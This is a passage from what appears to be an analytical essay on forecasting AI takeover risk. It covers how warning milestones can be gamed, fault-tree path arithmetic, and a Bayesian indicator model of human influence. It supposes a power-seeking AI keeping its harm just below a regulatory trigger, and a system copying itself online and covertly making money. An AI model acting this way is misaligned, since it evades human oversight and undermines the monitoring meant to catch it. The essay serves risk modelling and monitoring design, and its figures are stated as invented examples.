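Companies may avoid reaching a milestone without reducing the danger. If regulators had to intervene once reported losses passed $1 billion, a company could start settling claims privately when losses reached $900 million. An AI system seeking power could likewise keep the harm it does just below the limit. It might do this without knowing the limit if its developers retrained every system that exceeded it.

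Suppose such adaptation reduced a milestone's sensitivity from 90% to 30%. In the example with a 10% starting estimate, not observing the milestone should lower the forecaster's estimate only slightly, to 7.6%. If she didn't know about the adaptation, she would lower it to 1.2%.

Publicity can cause false alarms too. Journalists might look for cases that meet a famous definition, and campaigners might argue that doubtful cases count. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20% while the sensitivity fell to 30%, seeing the milestone should raise her estimate to 14%, rather than the 67% she would get from the old figures.

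People can also get used to a milestone. In his exchange with Aschenbrenner for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that copies itself onto the internet and secretly makes money. He thinks people might not correct this and might live with it, as they do with many other problems. Even if the first such case were a powerful warning, later ones might not make the news once there had been a hundred.

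Auditors could keep some indicators secret or change them every year to make them harder to game. The public would then have to trust the auditors, and a forecasting site couldn't use the hidden indicators. Indicators that are hard to fake are better to publish. A company can easily reclassify a loss, but running a port for a day without AI requires people who know how to do it.

### Other ways to build the model

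Modellers can include covert and gradual paths by giving each its own chain. Chin, for example, builds a separate model for each type of catastrophe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) starts with six conditions for a rapid catastrophe and finds three routes through them. On the first route, an AI system gets access to something dangerous that already exists. On the second, everything the system needs is digital. The third requires new physical technology, and slow experiments prevent a rapid catastrophe however intelligent the system is. A single chain with a step for physical experiments would leave out the first two routes.

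*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the arithmetic. Steps that must all succeed go through an "AND gate", which multiplies their probabilities, and alternative routes go through an "OR gate". If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose Carlsmith's chain gives a 5.4% chance of takeover, and takeovers by manipulation, economic pressure and legitimate delegation have chances of 3%, 4% and 2%. The total is 13.7% if the four paths are independent, 14.4% if no two can occur together, and 5.4% if the other three succeed only when Carlsmith's does. The methodology represents shared causes with a common "parent", such as an attacker's skill. For takeovers, the parent might be how well people can align AI systems.

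Separate chains show clearly which path someone is worried about, but they can overstate the total risk, just as long chains can understate it. A modeller who thinks of 20 paths and gives each only a 2% chance gets a 33% chance of takeover overall. Chin also finds that people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to produce few concrete scenarios or risk models, so modellers may have little to build a chain from.

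A simpler change is to let any of several signs meet the milestone. Suppose four signs each have a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and are independent. These are the results for a forecaster who starts at 10%:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Estimate if met | Estimate if not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |
| Any of the four | 87% | 19% | 34% | 1.7% |
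| At least two of the four | 52% | 1.4% | 81% | 5.1% |

Requiring only one sign makes it much more reassuring when none appears, while requiring two makes an alarm much more convincing. But these benefits depend on the signs being independent. If a covert system that avoids one sign avoids them all, watching four signs is no more sensitive than watching one. False alarms with separate causes would still add up, so seeing no signs would leave the estimate at 7.6%, higher than if a single sign were watched and didn't appear. A combined milestone is also hard to interpret when estimating the next step in a chain, since a trillion dollars of damage and a failed attempt to replace a supplier may lead to very different futures.

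A more ambitious model requires no milestone. It assumes that nobody can observe human influence directly, and uses measurements as noisy evidence about it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this general approach to cyberattacks, building networks in which AI models' scores on security tests change the estimated chance that a ransomware attack succeeds.

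Here is a small invented version for takeovers. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that human influence is already low. The risk of takeover is 40% if it is low and 2.5% if it is high, so the total is 10%. She then looks at three indicators:

| Indicator | Chance if influence is low | Chance if influence is high |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to take computing power away from AI systems mostly fail | 70% | 10% |
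| Human reviewers miss most planted errors | 60% | 20% |
| A month without AI would be extremely expensive | 80% | 50% |

If all three are present, the chance that influence is low rises to 89%, and the risk of takeover rises to 36%. If only the expensive outage is present, the risk falls to 4.8%, because people still seem able to give orders and check the work. The model can therefore give a lower risk for a useful technology than for one that people no longer control.

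The result is only as accurate as the six percentages in the table, and there are no past AI takeovers to estimate them from. The calculation also assumes that the indicators are independent once we know how much influence people have. If the first two came from the same audit and always agreed, only one should count, and the risk with all three present would be 30% instead of 36%.

The cyberattack networks estimate the overall chance of a successful attack, but they can't be used to answer every question about it, such as how success with one tactic affects the chance of success with another. A takeover model with the same limitation might produce an overall risk estimate without showing which path was responsible for it.

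| Model | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One chain with an added branch | Includes takeovers that skip the milestone | The added probability may be a guess |
| A chain for each path | Shows where people disagree | Many estimates, and a risk of counting the same takeover twice |
| Any of several signs | Fewer missed takeovers, if the signs are independent | More false alarms, and a less meaningful next step |
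| Human influence with noisy indicators | Uses weak and gradual evidence | Percentages that nobody can check against past cases |

Separate chains are probably the best choice for a published risk estimate, because readers can see which paths the author considered and replace any number they disagree with. The indicator model is better suited to yearly monitoring, where gradual change matters more than a single event. Someone with only an hour could keep Carlsmith's six premises and add one more number, the chance of a takeover if the trillion dollars of damage never happens.
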